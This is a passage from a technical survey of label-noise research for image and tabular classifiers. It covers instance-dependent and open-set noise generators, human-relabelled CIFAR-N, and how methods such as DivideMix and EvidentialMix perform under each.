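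Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021), divide images into confusing ones, which annotators may mislabel, and unconfusing ones, which they never mislabel. They assume that a confusing image's recorded label depends on its appearance and not on its true class. They built two noisy datasets. For CIFAR-100, they trained a simple network without the convolutional layers usual for images and replaced the labels with its predictions, 69.3% of which were correct. For CIFAR-10, they grouped the images by features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and gave every image in a group the group's most common label, which left 65.75% of the labels correct. Neither method lets researchers set the noise rate directly, because it depends on how good the model or the grouping is.

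Real datasets often have several annotators of uneven skill. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) gives each annotator j a separate rule hⱼ(x) for turning an image into label probabilities, so ordinary instance-dependent noise is the case with one annotator. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), Gu, Masotto and colleagues simulate a group of annotators by training "rater" models on part of a clean dataset and using them to label the rest. This produces several noisy labels per image and information about each rater, but the final dataset is smaller because it leaves out the images used to train the raters. Their released CIFAR-10 benchmark has three versions, with about 11%, 19% and 48% of labels wrong, with worse raters producing more noise. The method assumes that people make mistakes in the same way as badly trained networks.

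### CILN: damaging the input on purpose

In all these generators, errors arise because a network finds an image confusing, and nobody can say why it does. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) introduces a framework that makes the cause explicit, called CILN (Corruption-Induced Label Noise). It damages the input in a known way and has a pool of models, called voters, label the damaged copy. In one example, a photograph of a dog loses contrast until only a dark silhouette remains and "cat" becomes a reasonable answer. In another, specks fill the gaps of a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8.

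The procedure applies one type of corruption at one severity to each example. The example's soft label is the average of the class probabilities assigned by all the voters. Methods that need a hard label use the prediction of one voter picked at random. The benchmark keeps both the clean and the corrupted images, so experimenters can pair the same labels with either. Training on the corrupted images simulates a case where the model sees what the annotators saw, while training on the clean ones simulates a case where the annotators worked from poorer copies.

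There are 90 settings over three datasets. Adult, the only one without images, is a table of census records.

| Dataset | Corruptions | Voters | Settings | Noise rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 types, such as blur, fog and pixelation, at 3 severities | 4 image models | 45 | 8.3% to 75.0% |
| MNIST | 11 types at 3 severities, 4 types at one | 4 image models | 30 | 5.9% to 71.5% |
| Adult | 5 types of missing or distorted values, at 3 severities | 5 models for tables | 15 | 14.7% to 26.3% |

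The MNIST corruptions would give 37 settings, but Islam and colleagues dropped seven that caused almost no uncertainty.

The voters also mislabel some undamaged images, so an optional "clean start" keeps only the examples that all voters label correctly before the corruption. With mild frost on CIFAR-10, this option lowers the noise rate from 10.1% to 2.8%, so at least 7 of the original 10 points came from images that some voter already got wrong. The option matters less with heavy corruption. Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel) at medium severity gives a rate of 49.2% without the clean start and 44.7% with it.

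### Measuring how much the noise depends on the example

Islam and colleagues measure this with "noise transition heterogeneity", or nth. Let pᵢ be the label probabilities of example i, averaged over voters, and let p̄ₖ be the mean of pᵢ over the set Iₖ of examples whose true class is k. Then

nth = (1/N) Σₖ Σ_{i ∈ Iₖ} ‖pᵢ − p̄ₖ‖²,

which is the average squared distance between an example's row of T(x) and the mean row of its class.

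In a dataset of two dogs, class-dependent noise gives both dogs the same row, for example (0.6, 0.4), with probabilities in the order (dog, cat). Both rows equal the mean, so nth = 0. If instead a clear photograph has the row (1, 0) and a blurred one has (0.2, 0.8), the mean is still (0.6, 0.4), so the class matrix is unchanged. But each row now differs from the mean by 0.4 in both places, which gives a squared distance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so nth = 0.32.

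The measure needs the probabilities behind each label. Applied to single hard labels, it would be positive even for class-dependent noise, because a dog labelled "dog" and a dog labelled "cat" would count as different rows. All the CILN settings that Islam and colleagues evaluated have a positive nth, but this is a weak test, since any variation between examples makes it positive. The size of nth is more informative. On CIFAR-10, it often rises with severity at first and then levels off or falls, because very heavy damage makes all images equally hard for the voters to classify.

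### Distance from human labels

The table compares some CIFAR-10 settings with the rater benchmark of Gu and colleagues at similar noise rates. The last column gives the distance to CIFAR-10H, a record of how groups of people labelled individual CIFAR-10 images. This distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap.

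| Benchmark | Noise rate | nth | Distance to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater benchmark, low noise | 10.8% | 0.088 | 0.180 |
| CILN, frost, severity 1 | 10.1% | 0.070 | 0.133 |
| Rater benchmark, medium noise | 19.4% | 0.121 | 0.301 |
| CILN, snow, severity 3 | 19.4% | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| Rater benchmark, high noise | 47.8% | 0.152 | 0.742 |
| CILN, contrast, severity 5 | 47.3% | 0.140 | 0.486 |
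| CILN, pixelation, severity 5 | 58.2% | 0.219 | 0.598 |

CILN comes closer to the human labels at every noise level, and Islam and colleagues conclude that it imitates human uncertainty better. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. People seldom disagree about CIFAR-10 images, so their labels are close to the true class, and a benchmark's distance from them should be only slightly larger than its noise rate. This holds for CILN, but the high-noise rater benchmark has a distance of 0.742 with only 47.8% of its labels wrong, and wrong labels alone cannot explain so large a difference. Poorly trained raters may spread their probability thinly over many classes even when their top guess is right. If so, the gap between the benchmarks partly reflects the raters' low confidence rather than unnatural mistakes.

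The clean start also brings CILN closer to the human labels in all ten settings for which the paper gives figures, mainly because it removes noise. For mild frost, the distance falls from 0.133 to 0.051. (The paper's text describes a slight increase in some settings, but its table contradicts this.) In a separate comparison, the ten settings closest to the human labels were all mild weather or digital corruptions. Much of this similarity comes from having few label errors. The CIFAR-10H annotators also saw undamaged images, and Islam and colleagues warn against using their own labels as a guide to how people would label badly damaged ones.

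### Attractor classes

Under some corruptions, images of many different classes get the same label, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. Gaussian noise at severity 3 raises the share of CIFAR-10 images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, from a tenth to nearly a third, and only 24% of the images with that label are frogs. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, adds 30 points to "frog" at the same severity. The strongest loss of contrast adds 19 points to "cat", and the strongest pixelation adds 20 points to "truck". In the high-noise rater benchmark, the largest gain for any class is 8 points.

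In the transition matrix, these errors are concentrated in a single column, while pair flipping puts each class's errors in a different column. The class that receives the errors depends on both the dataset and the corruption. On MNIST, impulse noise (scattered specks) and brightness changes shift labels towards 8, and rotation shifts them towards 2. On Adult, missing values tend to shift labels towards the majority class. At high noise rates, small-loss methods do far worse with this kind of noise than on the rater benchmark.

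### Annotators who see part of the evidence

Someone may put a product in the wrong category after looking at its photograph without reading the description. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (Zou and Xia, 2026) simulates this kind of error for data with several modalities (kinds of input, such as images, text and sound). For each example, its generator picks at random either all the modalities or all but one. An example with an image and a text therefore goes to a simulated annotator who sees both, only the image or only the text, each with probability one third.

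A classifier trained on the chosen combination simulates the annotator. It is an evidential classifier, which outputs an amount of evidence for each class and an overall uncertainty. The uncertainty sets how likely the example is to be mislabeled, and the evidence determines the wrong label. This assumes that an annotator who lacks a modality makes errors like those of a model that lacks it.

Zou and Xia apply this noise to six datasets at rates of 40% and 50%, and compare it with a version in which the simulated annotator always sees every modality. Both versions have the same noise rate, so hiding a modality changes which examples are mislabeled but not how many. It made little difference to standard training. At 50% noise on food photographs with text, standard training scored 82.1% when annotators saw only some modalities and 82.5% when they saw all of them. On aerial images with captions,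 the scores were 96.7% and 95.0%. Asymmetric noise lowered the score on the aerial images much more, to 77.2% at a 40% rate.

### Errors far from the boundary

Many of these generators put the errors where classes meet. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), compared this kind of noise with errors placed elsewhere. They created points in a plane from up to ten bell-shaped clusters, one per class, some overlapping. Because they knew the true class probabilities at every point, they could place errors precisely. They trained a small network on 100 points per class, at noise levels from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, five times from different random starts.

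They used five kinds of noise. In one, every point is equally likely to get a wrong label, and its position affects only which wrong label it gets. Another is more likely to flip the points least typical of their class, and a third the most typical. The last two depend on the ratio between the probability of the true class and that of the most probable other class. "GapMin" mostly flips points where this ratio is low, which lie near the class boundary, and "GapMax" mostly flips points where it is high, which lie far from the boundary.

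GapMax did the most harm, clearly lowering accuracy even at noise levels of 10% and 20%. Flipped labels near a class boundary shift it slightly, in a region where the clean data were already ambiguous, but flipped labels far from it can create a false boundary in the middle of a class. For example, if 10% of all labels are wrong and they all fall on the most typical 15% of each class, two thirds of the labels in that region are wrong, and a classifier that fits them will misclassify the easiest examples. When every point was equally likely to be flipped, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy under class-dependent noise.

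For CIFAR images the true probabilities are unknown, so Oyen and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity instead. An algorithm gives each image a hash, a code that is close to the codes of images with similar shapes, and the average hash of a class is its centre. Images much nearer to their own class's centre than to the others count as far from the boundary, and the GapMax rule mostly flips the labels of these images. In the class-dependent comparison, labels flip between classes with nearby centres. The table shows a standard network's test accuracy in percent. The spread is the number of wrong classes that a class's errors are divided among.

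| Dataset and spread | 20%, class-dependent | 20%, GapMax | 40%, class-dependent | 40%, GapMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 42.2 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 | 57.5 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 39.3 |

On CIFAR-10 the difference is one to three points, and in one case it favours GapMax. On CIFAR-100 it is three to eight points. The effect is much weaker than on the artificial data, probably because shape similarity is a poor guide to how typical an image is of its class, so the flips were not concentrated where they would hurt most. Oyen and colleagues also expect real errors to occur where the evidence is ambiguous, so GapMax is better treated as a bad case than as a model of how annotators make mistakes.

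### The generating model leaves its mark

Each of these generators needs a way to decide which examples are confusing, and that choice affects the labels. Xia and colleagues use a random weighting of pixels, Oyen and colleagues use a code for visual shape, and the others use one or more trained models. Swapping the model changes the noise, even if its name and rate stay the same. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool of voters may produce different attractor classes. A large share of blurred photographs labelled "frog" may reflect their four image models more than how people see blur.

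The problem is worst when the generator resembles the classifier under test. Chen and colleagues used the same network and training settings in all their experiments, so the wrong labels came from the confusions of the same kind of network that then learned from them, which very likely made them easy to fit. Their comparison with uniform noise therefore mixes the effects of instance-dependent noise with those of the set-up. Generating the noise with one kind of model and training another would help to separate the two, as would using human labels for the same images, such as those in CIFAR-N. A generator based on the confidence of a network trained on clean labels has a related bias, because it puts errors on the images that network is unsure about, and people may be unsure about quite different ones.

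## What happens when the true class is not among the allowed labels?

Label noise is called open-set when an example's true class is not among the allowed labels. Suppose someone builds a training set for a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by labeling every result of a web search for "wolf" as "wolf". Results that show a dog are ordinary closed-set noise, because "dog" is an allowed label. Results that show a fox, a book cover or a sports logo are open-set noise, because no allowed label is right for them. This example comes from *EvidentialMix* (Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020). The term "open-set noise" comes from *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which uses the example of a search for "jasmine" that returns a cartoon character as well as the plant.

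A photograph of a fox labelled "wolf" can be treated as a label error or a data error. If it is a label error, the photograph is fine and its correct label, "fox", is missing from the list of classes. If it is a data error, the photograph doesn't belong in the training set. The second reading fits the definition of label noise poorly, because label noise is supposed to change only the labels and not the distribution of inputs, and here the training set contains foxes while the test set has none. Researchers nevertheless usually simulate open-set noise by replacing images. Wang and colleagues, for example, replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with outside images and left the labels and class sizes unchanged.

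Relabelling cannot correct an image whose true class is not among the allowed labels. If the only labels are "dog" and "wolf", a method can correct a dog labelled "wolf", but any label it gives a fox will be wrong. DivideMix replaces suspect labels with the networks' own predictions, so it will label the fox a wolf or a dog and train on the result. An extra class called "unknown" would give the fox a correct label, but the method would first have to find the foxes. When Wang and colleagues moved the images they had detected into such a class, accuracy was 73.1%, against 68.4% when they deleted them and 79.3% for their full method. Both simpler versions also lacked one of the full method's loss terms, which accounts for part of their gap to the full method. The detected images included some correctly labelled ones near a class boundary, so deleting them wasted useful data.

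### Two early benchmarks

The full 2018 method looks for images whose features lie in a sparser region than those of their nearest neighbours in the same class. It repeats this search every ten epochs, gives suspect images less weight, and trains the network to push their features away from those of trusted images. In three tests, the outside images came from CIFAR-100, a shrunken ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In three others, they were CIFAR-10 images ruined by random noise, by blanking out 75% of the picture or by loss of resolution. Across the six tests, standard training scored between 56.4% and 62.9%, and the 2018 method between 74.5% and 80.4%.

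Forward loss correction, which has no provision for unknown classes, beat standard training by eight points when the out-of-class images came from ImageNet and by almost nothing when they were house numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that some ImageNet pictures resemble CIFAR-10 classes so closely that they act as closed-set noise. This is plausible, since a lynx labelled "cat" is nearly right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because forward correction gained most, almost eleven points, on images ruined by random noise.

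Web searches return images with both closed-set and open-set label noise, and Sachdeva and colleagues built the first benchmark that includes both in controlled amounts. It sets the share of labels that are wrong, the share of those errors that are closed-set, and the source of the open-set images. Their method, EvidentialMix, trains a network with a loss that accounts for the uncertainty of its predictions. Correctly labelled images tend to have a low loss because the network confidently predicts the given label. Closed-set errors have a high loss because it confidently predicts a different class. Open-set images fall in between because its predictions are uncertain. In each epoch, the method drops this middle group and trains a second network on the rest, much as in DivideMix.

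The table shows the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when 60% of the labels are wrong and the foreign images come from CIFAR-100. RoG builds simple classifiers on features from several layers of a trained network.

| Method | All errors closed-set | Half of each | All errors open-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 83.1 | 84.1 | 88.2 |
| Wang and colleagues' 2018 method | 77.1 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
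| DivideMix | 94.4 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| EvidentialMix | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.6 |

Open-set noise harms the upper two methods less than closed-set noise does, and the lower two more. The number of usable images probably explains this. Closed-set noise leaves all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in place, and a method that recovers their labels can learn from every one. Open-set noise at this rate replaces 30,000 of them, so even perfect detection leaves only 20,000. EvidentialMix did best in 17 of the benchmark's 20 settings. One of the three exceptions was 60% pure open-set noise with ImageNet pictures, where DivideMix scored 92.5% and EvidentialMix 91.2%, although EvidentialMix was designed for open-set noise.

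### A matrix with rows for unknown classes

Loss correction relies on a transition matrix with one row per known class, so a fox has no row. *Extended T* (2020) added a row, treating all foreign images as one extra class. Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, give each unknown class its own row. With A known and B unknown classes, their matrix for an image x has A + B rows and columns:

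T = [ T_in  0 ; T_out  0 ]

The upper rows, T_in, are the closed-set matrix. The lower rows, T_out, give the chance that an image of each unknown class receives each known label. The last B columns are zero because no image is labelled with an unknown class.

If pᵢ is the clean probability that x belongs to class i, the open-set noise ratio of x is the total probability of the unknown classes, since an image from any of them must get a wrong label. The closed-set ratio is the sum of (1 − Tᵢᵢ)pᵢ over the known classes. Feng and colleagues give an example with two known classes, 0 and 1, and one unknown class, 2, in which an ambiguous image has clean probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The table gives two possible matrices for this image.

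| Class | Clean probability | Row in matrix A | Row in matrix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 (known) | 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 (unknown) | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In both cases the open-set ratio is 0.7 and the closed-set ratio is 0.2. Under A, the probability that the recorded label is 0 is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the probability that it is 1 is 0.45. Under B, the probabilities are 0.45 for label 0 and 0.55 for label 1.

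That swap changes the classifier's prediction. Feng and colleagues measure harm by error-rate inflation, which is the classifier's error on x minus the lowest error any classifier could achieve, counting only known classes. With class 2 excluded, the image belongs to class 0 with probability 1/3 and to class 1 with probability 2/3, so the best prediction is class 1, which is wrong a third of the time. A model that reproduces the recorded labels under B predicts class 1 and has no inflation. Under A it predicts class 0 and is wrong two thirds of the time, so the inflation is 1/3, multiplied by how often the image appears. The same two noise ratios can therefore cause no harm or considerable harm.

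### Is open-set noise milder?

To get a definite comparison, Feng and colleagues assume that each image almost certainly belongs to one class. They compare two images that are equally likely to turn up and have the same total noise ratio, one with more open-set noise and the other with more closed-set noise. According to their theorem, the image with more open-set noise has the smaller error-rate inflation, both for a model that has fitted the noisy label probabilities and for one that has memorised the recorded labels.

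Much of this result follows from testing only on the known classes. Under the assumptions, the two images can differ substantially only if one almost certainly belongs to a class outside the allowed labels and the other almost certainly does not. Suppose the allowed labels are wolf and dog, and the images show a fox and a dog. The fox's label is always wrong, so for equal noise the dog's label must nearly always be wrong too, which is much more noise than the 40% common in benchmarks. A model that learns the wrong label for the dog misclassifies it, but the model can't lose accuracy by misclassifying foxes because the test set contains only wolves and dogs.

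The theorem also changes the labels of a single image and holds everything else fixed. In a real network, training on foxes labelled "wolf" also alters the predictions for wolves and dogs. An image that clearly belongs to none of the allowed classes can lower the known-class score only through this effect, which the theorem leaves out, so experiments are needed to answer the practical question.

Most of the experiments with standard training agree with the theorem. Feng and colleagues built two datasets, CIFAR100-O and ImageNet-O, that take their known and unknown classes from the same source, so the foreign images do not also differ in style. On both datasets, open-set noise lowered accuracy much less than closed-set noise. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, found the same on CIFAR-10. Standard training reached 88.5%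 accuracy with 40% of the images replaced by CIFAR-100 images, and 86.9% with only 20% symmetric noise.

The 2018 results do not fit the description of open-set noise as milder than closed-set noise. Standard training scored 62.4% at 40% closed-set noise and did worse with five of the six sources of foreign images. Only CIFAR-100 images did better, at 62.9%, with the same 40% replacement that Wei and colleagues used. The 2018 network was much smaller and trained without altered copies of the images, so the training set-up may matter as much as the noise. The EvidentialMix benchmark is a second exception, because methods that repair labels lose more accuracy to open-set noise than to closed-set noise. "Milder" is a fair description for standard training with modern networks, as long as the model is used only on images from the allowed classes.

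### Easy and hard foreign images

Sachdeva and colleagues saw no obvious open-set counterpart of asymmetric noise, because nobody has a transition matrix from ImageNet's classes to CIFAR-10's. Feng and colleagues supplied one by defining two forms of T_out. In "easy" open-set noise, every entry is 1/A, so each unknown class is spread evenly over the known labels. In "hard" open-set noise, each unknown class goes entirely to the most similar known class, so all the foxes might be labeled "dog". The names refer to how easy the noise is to detect.

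Which of the two does more harm depends on how the model has learned. Suppose the known classes are dog, cat and truck, and a blurred photograph has clean probabilities of 0.18 for dog, 0.16 for cat, 0.06 for truck and 0.60 for fox. Among the known classes alone, dog is 45% likely, cat 40% and truck 15%. Suppose also that hard noise causes foxes to be labelled "cat".

- **Fitted model.** Easy noise adds 0.20 to each known class, giving 0.38 for dog, 0.36 for cat and 0.26 for truck. Dog still leads, so the model's answer doesn't change. Hard noise adds all 0.60 to cat, which then leads with 0.76, and the model answers "cat", which raises its error on known classes from 55% to 60%.
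- **Memorising model.** The model repeats whichever label the image happened to receive. Under easy noise, this label matches the known class with probability 0.38 × 0.45 + 0.36 × 0.40 + 0.26 × 0.15, about 35%. Under hard noise the figure is about 39%.

Easy noise adds the same amount to every known class, so it can never change which one ranks highest, and a fitted model is safe from it. A memorising model is not, and easy noise often gives it an absurd label such as "truck", while hard noise gives it a label close to the true class. Feng and colleagues prove in general that easy noise harms a fitted model no more than hard noise does, and harms a memorising model at least as much. The result for memorising models requires the hard label to be a sensible one. If hard noise labelled the foxes in the example "truck", it would be worse than easy noise for both models.

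In the experiments, the fitted model was a single linear layer on a frozen pretrained network, and the memorising model was a network trained from scratch. Their accuracies followed the predicted order. The next table gives results for standard training on CIFAR100-O. Accuracy is the fraction of known-class test images classified correctly. AUC, the detection score, is the chance that the model is more confident about a random known-class test image than about a random foreign one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

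| Noise rate | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | AUC, easy | AUC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.804 | 0.770 |
| 20% | 0.804 | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.728 |
| 30% | 0.770 | 0.842 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| 40% | 0.714 | 0.829 | 0.754 | 0.664 |

At 40% noise, accuracy is lower with easy noise than with hard noise (0.714 against 0.829), but AUC is higher (0.754 against 0.664). A network that has learned to label foxes "dog" still recognises dogs, but it also labels foxes as dogs with high confidence. This is why Feng and colleagues want papers to report detection of foreign images alongside accuracy. Generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy, another robust loss, made little difference. At 40% hard noise, their accuracies were 0.800 and 0.814, both lower than that of plain cross-entropy. The theory behind such losses assumes that every image's true class is among the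 allowed labels.

### Foreign images as protection

Wei and colleagues tested whether open-set noise always does harm. They kept the whole CIFAR-10 training set and added images from a collection of 300,000 random photographs, after removing any that belonged to CIFAR classes. Each added image had a fixed random label. When the CIFAR-10 labels were clean, the added images stopped lowering accuracy once there were enough of them. When the CIFAR-10 labels had 40% symmetric noise, adding many of these images raised accuracy above that of standard training. As a control, they added randomly labelled images that did belong to the ten classes, which lowered accuracy in both cases.

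Their explanation is that memorising thousands of meaningless labels uses up some of the network's capacity, so it takes longer to memorise the wrong labels in the real training set. Consistent with this, the loss on those wrong labels stayed higher as more foreign images were added. To keep that capacity occupied with a limited supply of images, their method, ODNL, gives every foreign image a new random label in each epoch, so the labels can never be memorised. The table shows its effect on standard training on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over the last five epochs.

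| Noise in the CIFAR-10 labels | Standard training | With ODNL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| 50% symmetric | 69.5 | 82.5 |
| 40% asymmetric (nominal) | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| 40% instance-dependent | 68.4 | 85.4 |
| 40% open-set | 88.5 | 91.5 |

ODNL's changing labels seem to matter as much as the foreign images. An older method, outlier exposure, also uses foreign images but trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes, which it can learn to do. At 40% symmetric noise, standard training scored 77.9%, outlier exposure 78.1% and ODNL 86.3%. Outlier exposure raised the AUC for detecting foreign images from 0.55 to 0.94, and ODNL raised it to 0.97.

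These findings are compatible with the losses on CIFAR100-O, where easy noise steadily lowered accuracy. The foreign images in CIFAR100-O were a fixed part of the training set, at most 40% of it, and the network could memorise their labels. Wei and colleagues instead added foreign images to the original ones, and found a benefit only when they added many. They tested only easy noise, in which labels are drawn independently of the image, and they warn that foreign images resembling their labelled class may behave differently. The CIFAR100-O results support this for detection, which suffers most under hard noise.

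Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Power of Open Set*, studied foreign images that do resemble a known class. They trained networks on a random 80% of the classes in each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and a small version of ImageNet, then used them to label images from the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the networks labelled nearly every dog a cat. On MNIST, they consistently labelled 7s as 2s but scattered 3s over several digits. Adding the confidently labelled foreign images to the training data and retraining raised accuracy on the known classes, most of all on the small ImageNet. Wan and colleagues call this "class expansion" because the class "cat" grows to include dogs, which apparently makes it easier to separate from the other classes.

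CECL first uses an existing noisy-label method to find correctly labelled images, then computes an average feature vector for each class from them. A suspect image close to the average of its assigned class joins that class. The others become "delimiters", which the network learns to keep away from every class. The CIFAR80N benchmark treats 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as unknown and adds closed-set noise. With 20% symmetric noise, CECL scored 77.2% on it, against 74.3% for the best competitor. Leaving out the delimiters reduced this to 75.9%, so using the clearly foreign images improved the score by just over one point. The gain from adding similar images to the known classes is harder to isolate.

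Known-class accuracy makes class expansion look better than it is, just as it makes open-set noise in general look less harmful. The test set contains no dogs, so calling dogs cats doesn't lower accuracy, but a user who shows the classifier a dog will be told that it is a cat. Later work mentions both class expansion and the claim that open-set noise can reduce overfitting to closed-set errors, but settles neither. Feng and colleagues take up the claim about overfitting, but their theorems address the separate question of which noise does more harm. They cite class expansion among studies that, in their view, mostly lack a solid analysis of open-set noise. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, describe CECL favourably but discard open-set images in their own method. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning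 with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space*, also filter out images from similar unknown classes, and report gains on CIFAR80N.

### Finding the foreign images

Filtering out images whose true class is not among the labels usually relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. This assumes that a model will be unsure about an image that fits none of them. Feng and colleagues proved that for a fitted model this works for easy noise, where entropy is at least as high as for a clean sample. For hard noise, entropy can be higher or lower than for a clean sample.

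If the image with clean probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 had a clean label, the two known classes would share the probability in the ratio 1:2, and the entropy would be 0.92 bits. Easy noise gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, which raises the entropy to 0.99 bits. Hard noise that sends class 2 to class 1 gives them 0.1 and 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, so a filter that removes high-entropy images would keep this one as clean.

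In experiments on ImageNet-O, with 40% open-set noise and 20 epochs of ordinary training, entropy also separated easy noise from clean images much better than it separated hard noise. Pretraining the network, whether on images alone or on images with captions, did not help much with hard noise.

Feng and colleagues report that a detector that doesn't use the noisy training set beat entropy for both easy and hard noise, but they show the result only as histograms, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The detector uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare a photograph with phrases of the form "A photo of class y". The score is the image's similarity to the phrase for its recorded label minus its highest similarity to the phrase for any other class on a reference list. A low score suggests a wrong label. Feng and colleagues suggest using either a short list of suspected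 true classes or all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The long list would contain the true class of every foreign image in ImageNet-O, but people cleaning web images often won't have a list that complete. A low score alone also can't separate a dog labelled "wolf" from a fox labelled "wolf", though the best-matching phrase might.

Feng and colleagues also ran four complete methods on CIFAR100-O. SSR selects images whose labels match those of their nearest neighbours in feature space, and it avoids relabelling images from outside the label set. DivideMix selects images by their loss. The paper's text swaps these two descriptions. EvidentialMix and DSOS both include steps designed for open-set noise. The standard training column repeats the accuracy from the earlier table.

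| Noise | Standard training | DivideMix | DSOS | EvidentialMix | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% easy | 0.804 | 0.783 | 0.846 | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| 40% easy | 0.714 | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| 20% hard | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| 40% hard | 0.829 | 0.675 | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.871 |

DivideMix, the strongest of the older methods on closed-set noise, did worse than no correction in three of the four settings, and was 15 points worse at 40% hard noise. EvidentialMix improved on standard training by 11 points at 40% easy noise but by only 4 at 40% hard noise, while DSOS improved on it by 5 points and less than one. The smaller gains on hard noise are consistent with these methods mainly detecting easy noise, although hard noise also leaves less accuracy to regain. SSR, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, matched or beat both without a step for detecting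 foreign images. Feng and colleagues think the specialised methods might do better with more careful tuning, and they did not investigate which components of each method were responsible for its score.

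## How do labels from people, web pages and models differ from simulated noise?

All the generators described so far follow a rule that a researcher chose. Checking those rules against real label noise requires a dataset with naturally occurring errors and known true labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* provides two such datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the CIFAR training images with new labels from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

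### People relabel CIFAR

Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and 747 people took part. Each CIFAR-100 image went to one worker, who first chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. The researchers rejected workers who answered in a fixed pattern but did not screen anyone for accuracy. CIFAR-10H, an earlier set of human labels, excluded people who got fewer than 75% of the easy images right, and about 5% of its individual labels are wrong.

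CIFAR-10N has five training sets built from its three labels per image. Three use only the first, second or third label, with noise rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%. "Aggregate" uses a majority vote, or a random pick if all three labels differ, which lowers the noise rate to 9.03%. "Worst" uses a wrong label whenever an image has one, which raises the noise rate to 40.21%. In CIFAR-100N, 40.20% of the fine labels and 25.60% of the group labels are wrong.

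For each image, the "worst" set uses a wrong label if any of the three workers gave one. The three single-label sets together contain about 53 wrong labels per 100 images, and these fall on about 40 of the images. At most 13 of those 40 can have more than one wrong label, so for at least 27 of them the other two workers gave the right answer. The "worst" set therefore contains real human confusions, but at more than twice the rate of any single-label set.

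People's labelling errors on CIFAR-10 look like a mixture of asymmetric noise and light symmetric noise. Trucks and automobiles get each other's label about 25% to 30% of the time, mislabelled animals mostly get the names of other animals, and the remaining errors are rare and spread out. The usual recipe for simulating asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 relabels trucks as automobiles but never the reverse. People make both mistakes, although they favour "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer".

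CIFAR-100N differs more from its simulated version, which keeps every error within a group of related classes. About 25% of the human labels fall outside the true group, and only 15% are wrong within it. Workers confused snakes and worms about 20% of the time. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong, so the noisy labels alone cannot identify the true class. Each class has 500 images, but workers chose "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times. Some errors are debatable. Several photographs of a man holding a flatfish are labelled "flatfish" in CIFAR-100, so "man" counts as an error.

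### Testing whether the errors depend only on class

The CIFAR-N researchers tested whether human errors depend only on the true class. If errors did, every group of deer images would get wrong labels in the same proportions.

1. They trained a network on the clean CIFAR-10 labels and used its last hidden layer to describe each image.
2. They split each class into five clusters of similar images, which gave 50 clusters.
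3. In each cluster they counted how often each of the ten labels occurred. The resulting frequencies, p_human, estimate the cluster's row of the transition matrix.
4. They generated class-dependent synthetic labels with the same average matrix as the human ones, and computed p_synthetic in the same way.
5. For each cluster they measured d₁ = ‖p_human − p_synthetic‖². As a yardstick they measured d₂, the same distance between two synthetic rows whose clusters differed only because of random alterations to the images.
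6. They repeated this ten times and compared the d₁ values with the d₂ values in a t-test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have the same mean.

The human rows were much further from the synthetic rows than the synthetic rows were from each other. If the noise depended only on class, the probability of such a difference would be 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, so the researchers rejected that hypothesis. When they tested each class separately, every class except automobile gave a probability below 0.05. For CIFAR-100N the overall probability was 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but only about half of the 100 classes were below 0.05 on their own.

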